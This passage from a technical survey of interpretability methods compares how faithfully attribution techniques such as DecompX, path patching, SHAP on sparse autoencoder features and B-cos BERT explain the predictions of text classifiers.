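*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) later compared DecompX with stronger competitors that also give signed scores. On ordinary fine-tuned BERT, DecompX scored 52.2 for comprehensiveness on news articles, compared with 45.0 for LIME and 44.0 for sampled Shapley values. On film reviews and HateXplain, it was level with Shapley values and ahead of LIME. DecompX therefore seems to be among the best methods for BERT by this measure, but its lead is much smaller than the original results suggest.

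### Replacing an activation

Tracing contributions still relies on assumptions, such as fixed attention weights. A causal intervention changes part of the computation and lets the rest of the network respond. In activation patching, a researcher runs the classifier on the original text, then on a slightly altered text, and stores the internal vectors from the second run. The researcher then runs the original text again, replacing one component's output with the stored vector. If the logits move much closer to those of the altered text, that component carries much of the alteration's effect on the output. Path patching also controls which later components receive the stored vector.

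Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 processed actors' names they had linked to positive or negative reviews. They took 200 positive reviews containing the name linked to negative reviews and patched in activations from copies in which a random name of the same length replaced it. Attention head 11.2, in the last or second-to-last layer, had by far the largest direct effect on the label, and two other heads had smaller effects. These heads attended more to the linked name than to random names. They depended on the feed-forward networks, especially the first, which apparently retrieves what the model has learned about the name.

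To check this account, the researchers ran reviews with random names but inserted the stored activations for this route alone. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the text contained the linked name. The route reproduced a little over half of the effect, so the rest must have come through other parts of the network. A token score could have shown that the name was a problem, but it could not have identified which heads to switch off. Switching off these heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point.

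Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, scores token i by

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal H}A_{T,i}^{l,h}\;\mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i^{l-1}W_{VO}^{l,h}\right)$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of heads with a large effect on the label, $A_{T,i}^{l,h}$ is the attention from the final position T to token i, and LD measures how far the transformed vector pushes the output towards one label. As in Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis, the attention weight multiplies a transformed vector, but its effect on the labels replaces its length. The method needs one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME in the same experiments.

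The method's scores show where in the text the model has gathered evidence, which may differ from where that evidence came from. In the rating "4/10", the method scores "10" higher than "4", because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can interpret the rating only at the end. If the model summarises a whole sentence at the full stop, the full stop may get the highest score. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is hard to avoid because the model mixes information between tokens. It could be worse in BERT, where every position can also draw on later words.

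When a researcher switches off an attention head, later heads can compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant. Eshuijs and colleagues studied only names as shortcuts, and other shortcuts may involve different parts of the model.

### Changing a concept instead of a word

Developers often want to know how a classifier's output depends on a concept that no single token represents. They may ask whether it would still rate a restaurant review as positive if the writer had complained about the food. *CEBaB* (2022) concerns how such real-world concepts affect the behaviour of language models.

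One can test an explanation of this kind by rewriting the review so that only the concept changes. Suppose praise for the food becomes a complaint and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.60. An explanation that predicted a fall of 0.25 was off by 0.05. Token scores do not directly predict this change. The score of "delicious" measures the word's effect relative to its absence, while the rewritten review might use "bland" instead and differ in several other words.

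*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) explains a model through a second model, the proxy. The proxy's explanation applies to the original only to the extent that both models respond alike when a concept changes, so a review rewritten to change that concept is a useful test of the proxy as well.

### SHAP scores for internal features

Attribution methods can also score a network's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested such scores on GPT-2 Small with film-review sentences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal vector, here from layer 7, as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. They trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from these features and explained its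 output with SHAP. Then they steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

Across 116 features, the sizes of the SHAP scores and steering effects had a rank correlation of 0.26. The signed scores and effects had a correlation of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. SHAP therefore gave some indication of which features mattered, but not of the direction of their effects.

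The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear classifier, that average is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling error. For example, a feature with a weight of +2 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the 2,000 sentences scores −0.04 if its background mean is 0.52, but +0.04 if its background mean is 0.48. The classifier's raw weights, which avoid this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the steering effects. SHAP scores for individual sentences also did better than the averages, but their correlation with the direction of a feature's effect was only about 0.14 among active features.

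The experiment also uses SHAP to explain the linear classifier but measures the effect of steering on GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. Its results apply to BERT only indirectly, since GPT-2 is a text generator and the scores are for internal features, not tokens.

Two other findings depend less on the averaging. When the sentiment classifier was a small neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with each other (0.42 to 0.80), but none predicted the direction of the steering effects. In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. SHAP distinguished the features that changed from random ones fairly well after an insertion (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but hardly at all after a deletion (0.52). This may be because deleting a word changes many features slightly.

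### Models whose computation supplies the explanation

Some researchers change the classifier so that its own computation yields the attribution scores. Wang and colleagues converted BERT into a B-cos model, a design from computer vision. They removed all biases and replaced each linear operation with

$$\mathrm{B\text{-}cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{T}x\,\left|\cos(x,\hat w)\right|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear operation. With B = 1.5, the value they used, an input with a cosine of 0.81 to the weights keeps 90% of its response, and one with a cosine of 0.25 keeps only half. Training therefore favours weights that closely match useful patterns in the input.

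Without biases, the network is equivalent to multiplying the embeddings by one matrix, which differs for each text. A token's score is its part of that product, and the scores add up exactly to the logit. Unlike DecompX, the method does not have to divide biases among the tokens.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a new test, the Sequence Pointing Game. The game joins segments from texts of different classes and measures what percentage of the positive attribution for each class falls on the matching segment. It resembles TextFocus but ignores negative scores. Attention weights, which are the same for every class, score 50 on the game. The table gives comprehensiveness first and the Sequence Pointing Game second, and higher is better for both.

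| Model and method | AG News | IMDb | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, gradient × input | 15.3 / 45.4 | 18.3 / 49.4 | 19.2 / 47.2 |
| Ordinary BERT, LIME | 45.0 / 80.3 | 51.5 / 60.2 | 22.6 / 57.6 |
| Ordinary BERT, sampled Shapley values | 44.0 / 82.9 | 58.3 / 71.3 | 44.9 / 67.2 |
| Ordinary BERT, DecompX | 52.2 / 84.5 | 57.9 / 63.3 | 44.9 / 66.8 |
| B-cos BERT, LIME | 58.0 / 79.3 | 70.1 / 60.0 | 40.8 / 59.1 |
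| B-cos BERT, own scores | 64.2 / 87.9 | 75.3 / 70.3 | 59.7 / 77.6 |

The B-cos scores did best in every comparison except the Sequence Pointing Game on IMDb, where sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT did slightly better. But as Crothers and colleagues showed, deletion scores from different models are not comparable. LIME's comprehensiveness on IMDb, for example, rises from 51.5 to 70.1 just because the classifier has changed. It is fairer to compare methods on B-cos BERT alone. There, the built-in B-cos scores beat LIME by 5 points on IMDb and 6 on AG News. On HateXplain, they beat gradient × input, the best post hoc method for that model, by about 15 points.

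### Accuracy and spurious cues

The B-cos conversion lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on AG News and HateXplain and by 4.2 points on IMDb. Twenty rounds of additional pretraining after the conversion reduced the accuracy drop on IMDb to 2.3 points and raised the Sequence Pointing Game score from 70.4 to 76.7, but required much more compute for training. Producing explanations with the converted model was at least nine times faster than with the strong post hoc methods Wang and colleagues timed, and took about a seventeenth of the memory DecompX needed.

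The converted model can also rely more on spurious cues. In HateXplain, 49% of posts containing the word "black" had the positive label. Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53% of these posts, B-cos BERT for 57% and a version with B = 2.5 for 74%. The design appears to have strengthened this bias, although clearer explanations may help developers notice it. The conversion also does not explain an existing classifier, because it fine-tunes a new one.

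Madsen and colleagues report a modest performance loss for Steerling-8B, their eight-billion-parameter text generator. Its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also claim that the performance loss from their approach does not grow with model size. These are the company's own results, and a text generator's benchmark scores cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy a BERT-sized classifier would lose.

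### Agreement and validity

In an August 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues apply their two conditions for faithfulness to internal explanations as well as input-token scores. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention, and *validity* means that training has prepared the model for the state the intervention creates, such as a feature with an unusual value.

An explanation's agreement with the model depends on which interventions one includes. In the three-word review from earlier, leave-one-out predicts the effect of deleting any one word, but not of deleting "superb" and "wonderful" together. Integrated Gradients predicts the effect of deleting that pair, but not of deleting either word alone. A claim of faithfulness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interventions.

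B-cos models do not automatically meet these conditions. Their scores add up to the logit for the original text, but masking "not" in "not good" also changes the matrix that multiplies "good", so the score of "not" may poorly predict how masking it changes the logit. Fine-tuning on complete texts also doesn't train the model to classify masked ones, which weakens the evidence from Wang and colleagues' deletion tests.

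Features from a sparse autoencoder need the same scrutiny. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features, and that random autoencoders can match trained ones on some tests. A feature's name can also be misleading, even when its score correctly predicts the effect of changing the feature. They give the example of a feature labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. A user who read only the label would miss the model's reliance on gender.
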